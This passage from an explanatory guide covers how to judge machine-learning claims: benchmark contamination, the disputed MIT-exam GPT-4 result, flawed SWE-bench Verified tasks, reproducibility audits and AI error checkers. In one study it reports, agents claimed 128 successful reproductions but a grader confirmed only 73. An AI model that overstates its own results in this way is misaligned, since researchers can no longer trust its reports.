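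Wrong reference answers can also help to detect contamination. If a model often gives the same wrong answers as the answer key, the key was probably in its training data. The model and whoever wrote the question could also make the same natural mistake independently, so an unusual mistake is stronger evidence than one that is easy to make.

Prompting can greatly change a model's score. According to Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting*, the same GPT-4 model went from 81.7% to 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions when researchers added worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a vote over several answers. The software that formats the questions also matters. Leech and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama that scored about 30% lower on a general knowledge test with one such program than with others. So comparing two models is fair only if both had similar help. Leech and colleagues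 describe an unfair comparison from the launch of Gemini, where Google compared its model's majority vote over 32 answers with a rival's single answer.

The amount of reasoning a model does before answering is another setting to check. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 79.3% right at its low setting and 91.7% at its maximum. Setting names differ between companies, so "high" for one model may not match "high" for another.

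Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, as pass@4 does, also raises scores when each attempt uses a different prompt. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), GPT-4 answered 65.8% of a Swiss university's questions correctly on average across eight prompting strategies, but 85.1% correctly with at least one of them.

Finally, a company can test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. This inflates the score in the same way as reporting the best of many training runs. Leech and colleagues cite a gain of 1.82% in image classification from picking the best of 10,000 random seeds. A reader can ask how many versions the company tested and whether customers get the one that produced the score.

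### A perfect score on MIT exams

One claim from 2023 had several of these problems. In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 questions from the mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reported that GPT-4 solved every question in a random test set of 288 questions without images.

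GPT-4 alone solved 90% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues then tried a second prompting method on the questions it had failed, a third on those still unsolved, and so on. The score rose to 93%, 95%, 97% and finally 100%. It couldn't have fallen, because they never retested the questions already counted as solved. GPT-4 also did the grading, by comparing each answer with the official solution.

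Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, began reading the questions on the day the claim went viral and doubted the dataset within two hours. According to 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), a Chinese news article on their critique, they found at least ten questions that nobody could answer from the information given. One required a variation on "problem 2" without including problem 2. With ten unanswerable questions, a model could legitimately score at most 278 of 288, or 96.5%, which rules out the claimed 100%.

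The students looked for the cause in the data and the code, and found several.

- **Answers in the prompt.** One method showed GPT-4 the three most similar questions in the dataset with their solutions. Some of these were nearly identical to the test question, and 14 of the 288 test questions were duplicates.
- **Repeated attempts.** The code asked for a new answer until the grader accepted one, up to 15 times per question. About 16% of the test was multiple choice. Someone guessing at random among four options would hit the right one within 15 tries 98.7% of the time.
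- **A programming mistake.** Some of the prompts had two inputs swapped, so the code told GPT-4 that it was the exam question and asked it to answer the name of an expert.

The students measured the similarity with a short script that found the longest run of text shared by a question and an example, and divided its length by that of the shorter of the two. This can overstate the problem because Zhang and colleagues put the introduction of a multi-part question in front of every part, so two parts can share most of their text and still ask different things. But the solution to one part often helps with the next, so such examples are also suspect.

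The students also reran the simplest prompt and graded 96 of the answers by hand, with help from volunteers. About 58% were correct, compared with the reported 90%. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives the result as 62.5% (60 of 96), which may include some answers the students classed as mostly correct. The grading was unfinished, but a gap of about 30 points is far too large to be due to chance on 96 questions.

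Leech and colleagues list this case under "outright lies", their category for fabricated results. The students' findings don't support that, because GPT-4 and its grader did produce the scores. According to Wccftech (2023), MIT professors among the co-authors stated that a colleague had posted the paper without many co-authors' consent and despite warnings about problems. That is a serious complaint, but it isn't an accusation of inventing numbers. The professors also said that GPT-4 "cannot get an MIT degree", whereas the students argued only that the paper hadn't shown it could.

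### Why unanswerable questions are useful

One way to check a benchmark score is to see whether the model got credit for questions that omit a fact needed to answer them. No model, however capable, can work out the answers to such questions, so credit means that the model had access to the answer, that it guessed, or that the grader accepted a wrong answer. The check therefore still works now that models solve research problems and a near-perfect score on undergraduate exams is no longer surprising.

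Enough questions can easily rule out guessing, since the chance of guessing ten four-option questions correctly is about one in a million. With open questions, a more common problem is that the missing fact has an obvious default, such as the usual value for gravity, which a good model will assume. Reviewers should therefore read the model's answers before drawing conclusions. An answer that points out the missing information is right even if the answer key disagrees, but one that states the missing value without explanation is a strong sign of a leak. Benchmark developers could deliberately include a few questions with missing information.

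### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified contains a recent case of the same kind. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks and keep 500. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. (Neither figure is possible for a single run on 500 tasks, so each must be an average over runs or cover fewer tasks.)

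The engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4%.

| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 49 |
| Tests check for extra features that the description leaves out | 26 |
| Other flaws | 7 |

In one task, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. But if none of the 82 were solvable from the description, the highest score a model could honestly earn would be 418 of 500, or 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

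GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that this setting was added in a later version of the software. The model could have learned this from the software's release notes without ever seeing the benchmark, but the task was supposed to be solvable from its description without that information. Models may also guess some of the required names correctly. OpenAI reports that models did better on tasks they had seen in training but doesn't estimate how many points this added overall, so 6.2 points is best treated as a rough upper limit on what it added through these 31 tasks.

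Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, so a model that solved 400 of the 500 would score 80.0% on the full set but between 79.3% and 82.6% on the smaller one, depending on how many of the 16 omitted tasks it had solved. It also upgraded the software around the model in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable.

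OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Using its recitation test, OpenAI found some contamination there too, but in fewer cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### One try or sixteen

Even without contamination or grading errors, a single percentage may not show how reliable a model is. Kelly and colleagues at Google built Humanity's First Exam to measure reliability. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 18 models in the main comparison had six tries at each question.

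The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. Kelly and colleagues estimate it from six tries at each question by calculating the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct. If one of the six is wrong, that chance is 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or one third. A group with 23 correct answers out of 24 therefore counts as 96% in the ordinary score but only 33% in the strictest one.

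| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models average 97% on a single try and 86% on the strict score. All five score 100% when one correct answer in 16 is enough.

If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. Actual scores are much higher because mistakes are concentrated in a few questions. Among the 12 best models, most groups with a mistake had mistakes on only one of the four questions.

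Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the 86% doesn't describe how models do on easy questions in general. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable, because individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models, and nobody tested whether the same person would get 16 in a row.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, and Kelly and colleagues had a rival company's model recheck those it marked wrong. About 3% of these were possibly correct. The researchers didn't recheck the answers marked right, so some wrong answers could still be counted as correct.

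Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of the 544 questions to limit contamination. This protection is imperfect because testing a model through a company's service means sending the company the questions. The company may later train on them, which Leech and colleagues list as one way a test can leak.

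## What do audits find when they rerun published experiments?

Outsiders often can't rerun a commercial language model under its original conditions, but they can retrain the models described in most machine learning papers. The errors an audit can find depend on how much of the original work the auditor reuses.

| What the auditor does | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
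| Runs the authors' code on their data | Misprints, missing files, settings that differ from the paper | Leakage, weak baselines and bugs, because the same code repeats them |
| Writes new code from the paper's description | Steps missing from the paper, bugs in the original code that raised the score | Weak baselines, and mistakes that the paper describes as part of the method |
| Tunes older methods as carefully as the new one and compares them | Weak baselines, gains that came from extra tuning | Wrong labels or duplicates in data that all the methods share |

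Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) uses "reproducibility" when a different team gets the same result with the original code and data, and "replicability" when the team uses new code or data. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* mentions an earlier author who used "replicability" for running the original code. When someone reports that a paper "failed to replicate", it is worth checking whether they ran the original code or used new code or data.

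### Reimplementing 255 papers

In the largest reimplementation study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff worked alone and tried to write code for 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He usually counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He was lenient about speed, so a paper that claimed a 700-fold speed-up passed if he got 300-fold.

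Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten were significantly related to whether he could reproduce it. Readability had the strongest link, and he reproduced all 45 papers that he needed to read only once. He succeeded more often with papers that gave their settings and less often with papers that had many equations per page. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, although he had access to one. Neither the year of publication nor the release of code made a significant difference. Raff didn't use the released code, so the result for code shows only that authors who share it don't describe their methods noticeably better.

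Raff also contacted authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may have supplied missing details, but they may also have encouraged him to keep trying.

Some of these findings are weaker than they look. Raff measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete implementation, so it partly measures how hard the paper was to reproduce. With 26 tests, about one would look significant by chance, so the links with equations (p = 0.004) and tables (p = 0.010) are less certain than the others. He was also the only programmer, and he chose papers that interested him, including many well-known methods.

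Raff rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. As he remembers it, the usual obstacles were unclear notation, missing steps and missing settings. One paper took him four and a half years, on and off, to reimplement. A failed reimplementation is therefore mostly evidence that the paper describes its method poorly.

### Neural recommender systems

Recommender systems choose films, songs or products for each user. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, searched the proceedings of six conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 26 papers that proposed a neural network for this task. Only 12 (46%) had usable code and data, even after the auditors emailed authors and waited 30 days for a reply. The audit therefore can't show whether the numbers in the other 14 papers were right.

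The auditors ran the 12 available neural methods on the original data with the original scoring rules. They compared them with a set of older methods and tried 50 combinations of settings for each. In eight cases, a simple method such as recommending what people with similar histories had liked performed better. Once the auditors included older machine learning methods, mostly linear models, only one of the 12 neural methods was clearly better than the older ones, and only on one dataset.

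The comparison slightly favoured the older methods, because there were up to 13 of them and the best score among that many is partly luck. The neural methods also kept their published settings. But the auditors found that seven of the 12 neural methods had an advantage too, because their original experiments had used the test data to decide how long to train the model or which score to report.

One of the 12, SpectralCF, did well only on the dataset for which its authors had supplied the training and test sets. That split didn't look random. When the auditors made new random splits, SpectralCF did worse than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

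These problems lasted partly because the papers used each other's methods as baselines. Neural Collaborative Filtering, a method from 2017, became a baseline for most of the later methods, although tuned older methods matched or beat it on both of its datasets. A later paper could correctly report an improvement over it without outperforming methods from the 1990s.

### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. Papers in this field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that the reported scores for the older methods were far too low. Many papers had copied these scores from earlier work instead of running the methods themselves. Some of the copied scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that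 used only a small part of the information in each batch of images and set an important parameter to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1.

Newer papers also changed several things at once. One widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger network than its competitors. Before any training on the task, its network scored 48.7% on a set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network. Another paper did not mention a training detail that added two points, according to a comment in its own code.

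Musgrave and colleagues retested 14 methods with the same network, 50 rounds of tuning that didn't use the test set, and ten training runs each. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

| Images | Before training on the task | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best of 12 newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
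| Cars | 46.9 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Shop products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

"A Metric Learning Reality Check" retested methods from papers that had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old ones. On the bird dataset, contrastive loss, a method from 2006, beat every newer one. On the other two datasets, the best newer method was three or four points ahead of it, a real gain but far less than a doubling. The retest may have been unfair to one method, FastAP, which did much better with larger batches.

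### Audits in 2026

AI agents have made it possible to audit whole conferences. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X conference. Authors first filled in a checklist of what their code should reproduce and what it couldn't.

The agent's check succeeded for 48 of the 133 results and failed for 85. After human review, only 17 of the 85 failures led to a request to the authors. The others often had an acceptable explanation, such as private data or an experiment that took too long to run. Three of the 48 successes also led to a request, because a run can finish without errors and still reveal a problem. All 20 issues were eventually closed, though some of the results remain unverified. Authors who declared a limitation in advance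 were less likely to get a request, so the 20 issues are mostly results that fell short of what the authors had promised. The number of irreproducible results could be higher.

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the website AlphaXiv organized a much larger effort, inviting people to reproduce papers from the ICML conference with coding agents. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

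Even a low rate of participant error could produce the 23%. The organisers extracted about 16 claims per paper, so if participants wrongly contested 1.6% of correct claims, about 23% of flawless papers would have at least one contested claim. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The organisers did recheck the claimed falsifications, and Dong and colleagues report that they withdrew one after finding that participants had compared running times in different units.

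### How well can AI agents reproduce papers?

The answer depends mainly on what the authors have released. With working code and data, agents now succeed almost every time. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can install a paper's software, run its code and answer questions about the output. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found errors in 15 tasks of its hardest version and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could read from an existing file without running anything. They published a corrected version with 39 tasks, on which the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 100%. Five others scored 97.4%, or 38 of 39. (The paper's text says four, but its results table lists five.)

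The software around the model matters a lot. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's own coding tool and 51.3% with another one, at the same reasoning setting. Agents that fixed the specific fault in the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program from scratch. Some faults had nothing to do with the research, such as a program that crashed because the path to its folder was too long.

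These scores are weak evidence about papers with broken code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench takes its tasks from a platform that favours projects already known to be reproducible.

A harder test, PaperBench, withholds the authors' code, asks agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, and grades them on criteria that the original authors helped write. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) cover the range between these two tests in *RECLAIM*. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, chose one central result from each, and gave agents whatever the authors had released.

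| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models, three of them open, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Each model had one try per paper. The table shows how much the original authors' files help, but it is a poor guide to the limits of AI because the strongest current models would probably do better.

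The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up early. Agents also claimed 128 successes, but a separate AI grader that checked the logs and output files confirmed only 73.

Salunkhe and colleagues counted 76 runs that followed the original paper's method faithfully but did not reproduce its reported result. They couldn't tell whether the agent, the paper or chance was responsible, because no human had tried the same experiments on the same computers. Chance can be a large factor. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) cites an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of a small network had accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

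Agents can already help researchers reproduce results faster. Nadgir and colleagues had five researchers try to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. Reproduction took about 2.1 times as long without an agent, and five of the 25 unassisted attempts hit the three-hour limit, while none of the assisted ones did. The study measured time and didn't check whether the reproduced results were correct.

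### Reproducing a number and confirming a claim

A successful rerun shows that the code produces the number in the paper, but not that the number supports the paper's claim. A program that fills in missing values using the outcomes, as in the civil war papers, will give the same inflated AUC every time. The recommender code that chose its training length on the test data will also reproduce its inflated score.

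Dong and colleagues note that a script may rebuild a table from results saved earlier, without repeating the experiment. A reviewer can check for this by deleting the saved results and rerunning the script.

A rerun can also support a paper's claim without matching its number. Raff's 300-fold speed-up was less than half the published figure, but it still supported the claim that the method was much faster. A one-point miss would matter, though, for a claim that one method beats another by half a point.

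To see how much a rerun should change a reviewer's mind, consider an invented set of 100 papers with public code. Sixty make sound claims, 30 have leakage or a weak baseline, and 10 print numbers that their code doesn't produce. A skilled auditor reproduces the printed numbers for 90% of the 90 papers whose code produces them, and for none of the other 10. That gives 81 successes, 54 of them from sound papers. An agent that reproduces only 41% of the same 90 papers has 37 successes, about 25 of them from sound papers.

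| Situation | Chance that the claim is sound |
|---|---|
| Before the rerun | 60% |
| After a success by either one | 67% |
| After a failure by the skilled auditor | 32% |
| After a failure by the agent | 56% |

A successful rerun adds little evidence in both cases, because papers with leakage pass as easily as sound ones. A failed rerun is strong evidence only if the auditor would normally have succeeded. To get much above 67%, the reviewer has to look for leakage or test the method against tuned baselines.

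### Using audits as a prior

Audits can help a reviewer estimate how often claims of a certain kind are wrong, which is the hardest number to find in the Bayesian calculation for surprising gains. But the success rates from different audits measure different things.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raff | Papers whose claims his own code mostly confirmed | 162 of 255 (64%) |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Papers with usable code and data | 12 of 26 (46%) |
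| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Methods clearly better than tuned baselines | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Dong and colleagues | Tables and figures that an agent checked successfully | 48 of 133 (36%) |
| Abid | Papers reproduced in full | 266 of 2,226 (12%) |

For a reviewer who doubts that a new recommender system beats older methods, the relevant figure is 1 of 12. Raff's 64% measures whether papers explain their methods well enough. The 12% from ICML depends on how much participants in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* could finish in 19 days, often with only $20 of computing credit. The 1 of 12 figure is also only a rough guide, because with so few papers the true share could easily be one in four.

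Audited papers aren't a random sample either, which can make problems look more or less common than they are. Like the reviews of leakage, audits tend to cover fields that researchers already distrust. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues started their study because others had reported weak baselines in similar research. But an audit that needs working code leaves out papers whose authors shared none, and one with a small budget leaves out expensive experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that needed more than 96 hours on a powerful graphics chip.

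Volunteer audits have their own selection bias because the volunteers choose which papers to check. The reproducibility challenge at NeurIPS 2019 covered only 173 of 1,427 accepted papers, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. In the 2022 edition of a similar challenge, 28 reports covered papers with complete code and data, and 10 of those papers were only partially reproducible by *CORE-Bench*'s count. Volunteers may choose papers because they admire them, doubt them or think they look easy to reproduce, and the results don't show which reason applied.

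A reviewer should therefore start from the audit closest to the paper in topic, age and type of claim, then adjust for what the paper provides. If a new recommender paper tunes its baselines as carefully as its own method and chooses its settings on validation data, it avoids the two most common faults in the 2015–2018 papers and deserves a much higher prior than one in twelve.

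## How well do AI systems find errors in papers and in their own results?

Rerunning a paper's experiments can take days. An AI system can list possible mistakes in the paper far more quickly, and Bianchi and colleagues report that theirs costs less than $0.50 per paper. Such a system helps a reviewer only if it finds a good share of the real mistakes without raising too many false alarms.

### A checker run on 2,500 papers

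Bianchi and colleagues' checker uses GPT-5 to read a paper and list objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, faulty derivations and contradictions. A second GPT-5 call removes any it judges to be false positives from this list and marks mistakes that could change a result or mislead a reader. Both calls ignore experimental design, so the checker does not look for weak baselines.

The 2,500 papers were a random sample from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and only 19 papers had no flags. To measure precision, the researchers took 60 papers with at least one potentially serious flag, checked all 316 flags in them by hand, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of these mistakes.

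These figures imply that the checker finds about 3.9 real mistakes in the average paper and misses about 2.6 more. This estimate is rough because precision was measured on papers that already had a potentially serious flag, and recall was measured on planted mistakes.

Many of the false flags came from unusual notation or from converting the PDF to text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root, so a correct formula looked wrong. A human can usually dismiss such a flag by looking at the page.

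Only 9.3% of the mistakes were in tables or figures, roughly one for every two papers. Another 54.0% were in mathematics, 31.4% in explanations in the text and 5.3% in cross-references. In a typical table mistake, a robotics paper gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. The 83.2% precision therefore mostly reflects how well GPT-5 checks formulas and prose, and its precision on reported results could be quite different.

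The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the fixes were right, so it correctly fixed 65% of the 240 mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues write in their abstract that it can correctly fix 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies, but that figure is the share of proposed fixes that were right.

### Are mistakes becoming more common?

The average number of flags per paper rose from 3.8 at NeurIPS 2021 to 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025, an increase of 55%, and from 4.1 at ICLR 2018 to 5.2 at ICLR 2025. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that papers at leading venues contain a growing number of errors.

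The NeurIPS increase is probably due in part to the conference requiring appendices in the main file from 2024, which gave the checker more pages to read in the later papers. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis with only the first ten pages of each paper. The number of flags and the share of papers with a potentially serious flag both still rose.

A rise in flags could also mean that the checker makes more false flags on recent papers, since Bianchi and colleagues report its precision only for the whole sample, not by year. GPT-5's knowledge ends in September 2024, so it might wrongly doubt a model or dataset released later. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated knowledge among the most frequent problems that users of a similar checker reported. But precision would have had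 to fall from 83% to 54% to explain the whole NeurIPS increase, which seems unlikely.

Some of the increase is probably real, then, although 55% overstates it. The increase doesn't necessarily mean authors have become more careless, because a paper with more formulas per page has more places for a mistake. The trend is also weak evidence about experimental results, since few of the flags concern tables or figures.

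### Errors that authors have admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. These include 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures and 18 mismatched values, but only four statistical errors and two in the setup of an experiment. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested. It found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a recorded error.

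The 6.1% precision probably understates how well o3 did. Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match a recorded error as false because they thought further real errors in these papers were highly unlikely, but Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that most papers contain several errors. If a paper has one recorded error and four unrecorded ones, a perfect checker that lists all five would get a precision of 20%.

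Newer systems do much better on proofs. Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments, spends more computing power on the difficult ones and merges the resulting reports. Jayaram and colleagues found that it caught 26 of the 29 SPOT errors they tested in equations and proofs (89.7%). The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 16 (55.2%) in a single attempt.

Jayaram and colleagues compare this with an earlier best of 21.1%, but that was o3's result on all 91 errors, including duplicated figures. Of the errors in equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% when given four attempts at each paper. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader than Son and colleagues, and they say the numbers aren't directly comparable.

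None of the 29 errors concerned an experiment, so the test provides little evidence of how well the tool checks empirical results. A survey at the ICML conference is slightly more informative. Of the 733 authors who answered after trying an earlier version, 31% had run new experiments because of its feedback. But only 64.8% said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact, and people who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer.

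### Errors planted on purpose

Admitted errors are scarce, so most evaluations insert errors into good papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite passages of ICML papers so as to invalidate one of each paper's main claims. The researchers then asked a new instance of the same model to find each error, and kept only the errors it missed. About 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's passed this and the other filters. The final set of 713 errors contains one per paper from each model's remaining errors.

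GPT-5 did best of five models, finding 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses per paper but only 9.0% with one. These figures underestimate the share of errors it would normally find, because the filters had removed the easy ones.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI systems find errors of different importance. A language model maps each paper as a graph that links its main claims to supporting claims, evidence and methods. It then writes contradictions of points in the graph and puts each one in a separate copy of the paper. A contradiction counts as more serious if fewer links separate it from a main claim. The benchmark has 1,164 contradictions from 257 papers. The researchers' own review system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims and fewer of those further away. A contradiction counted as found if any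 of four reviews mentioned it.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times didn't find more errors, but pooling all the systems raised the total to 93. Reviewing the output would take a lot of reading, since GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven systems in the results table made about 3,600 in total, including duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were wrong.

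### Twelve AI reviewers on the same papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both missed errors and false flags. The study used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, with three altered copies and one clean copy of each. Each altered copy had one mathematical error, one numerical error, one citation error and one general error, for a total of 357. The errors ranged from subtle (a small change in the second decimal place) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100).

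The reviewers included three leading models, each tested with a one-sentence request for a referee report and separately with a 978-line list of instructions. They also included the coding agent Claude Code and the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which runs separate modules for each type of error. The table gives the share of errors each reviewer found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
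|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | | 70.6% | | 76.7% |

With the short prompt, the best of the three models scored about 50 points higher than the worst in both fields. The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. Gemini found 11% of the mathematical errors in the machine learning papers with the short prompt and 62% with the long one. A reviewer who only asks a model for a referee report may therefore miss errors that the same model would find if asked to check the calculations.

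Skepthical's lead in astrophysics shrank to less than two percentage points when Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a shorter version of the instructions. GPT-5.5 then found 68.9% of the errors.

A panel of models and some exact checks judged whether each flag on the clean copies was false. In astrophysics, every reviewer had less than 9% of its flags judged false, except for two small open models that found almost no errors. In machine learning, the share was 11.5% to 22.7% for the three models with the long prompt and below 10% for most of the others. Skepthical's share was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

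Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. The panel judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. The researchers used Skepthical's own module as the judge for mathematics, which may have favoured Skepthical. A human checked the detection results for only one paper, and no human checked the false flags.

These rates are calculated per flag, not per paper. Skepthical raised 99 flags on the 15 clean machine learning papers, or between six and seven per paper. The panel judged four of them false, or about one for every four papers. Most of the others were reasonable criticisms or open to debate, since the clean copies were ordinary preprints with faults of their own.

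### What planted errors leave out

Planted errors usually contradict something else in the paper. In an example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a statement that training used distinct splits is changed to say that training and evaluation used the same split. The setup section still describes separate splits, so an attentive reader can spot the contradiction. In a paper with real leakage, every sentence may describe distinct splits, and the overlap exists only in the data or code.

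AI systems also struggle to notice missing information. The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all deletions, such as removing the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. This matters for detecting leakage, because papers with leakage often don't describe the split. A reviewer can compensate by asking the model directly whether the paper says how the data were split, and by which unit.

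The mix of errors is also artificial. Zubeldia and colleagues planted equal numbers of each type, and Litvak spread the errors evenly over the categories, but nobody knows how often each kind occurs in real papers. A high score may therefore come mostly from catching errors that are rare in practice.

Real errors seem harder to find than planted ones. Teo and colleagues also tested their system on withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong. It raised a similar concern for 26.07% of them and named the exact error for 16.11%. All eight percentages in this test fit a set of 211 papers, which would make these 55 and 34 papers. These results aren't directly comparable with the 70% for planted errors, because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, and some authors had explained the error only vaguely. In a separate check of 50 planted contradictions, though,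 human raters found that 34% didn't fit well with the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to notice.

Most collections of real errors are also incomplete. Son and colleagues excluded errors that a reader could find only with outside data or code. This is fair to a system that sees only the paper, but it leaves out the kind of error that caused the false results on civil war and cancer microbes.

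### When serious errors are rare

Bianchi and colleagues' precision of 83.2% is high partly because nearly every paper contains some small mistake. Errors that overturn a main result are rarer, so an equally skilled checker that looked only for those would produce a larger share of false flags.

Suppose a checker finds 70% of the papers with such an error and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. In a set of 1,000 papers, the results depend on how many have a serious error:

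| Papers with a serious error | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 7 | 99 | 93% |
| 50 (5%) | 35 | 95 | 73% |
| 200 (20%) | 140 | 80 | 36% |
| 400 (40%) | 280 | 60 | 18% |

The 10% is a guess, because the evaluations above don't separate false flags of serious errors from other false flags. If 5% of papers have a serious error, more than half of the checker's flags would be false even if it wrongly flagged only 5% of the sound papers.

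A better model would help, and so would a second check that doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. In the 5% row, a second check that rejects 90% of false flags and keeps 90% of correct ones would leave about 32 correct flags and 10 false ones. About three quarters of the remaining flags would be correct, up from about a quarter. Asking the same model again is a poor second check because it may misread the same table in the same way.

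### Letting the model read and the code calculate

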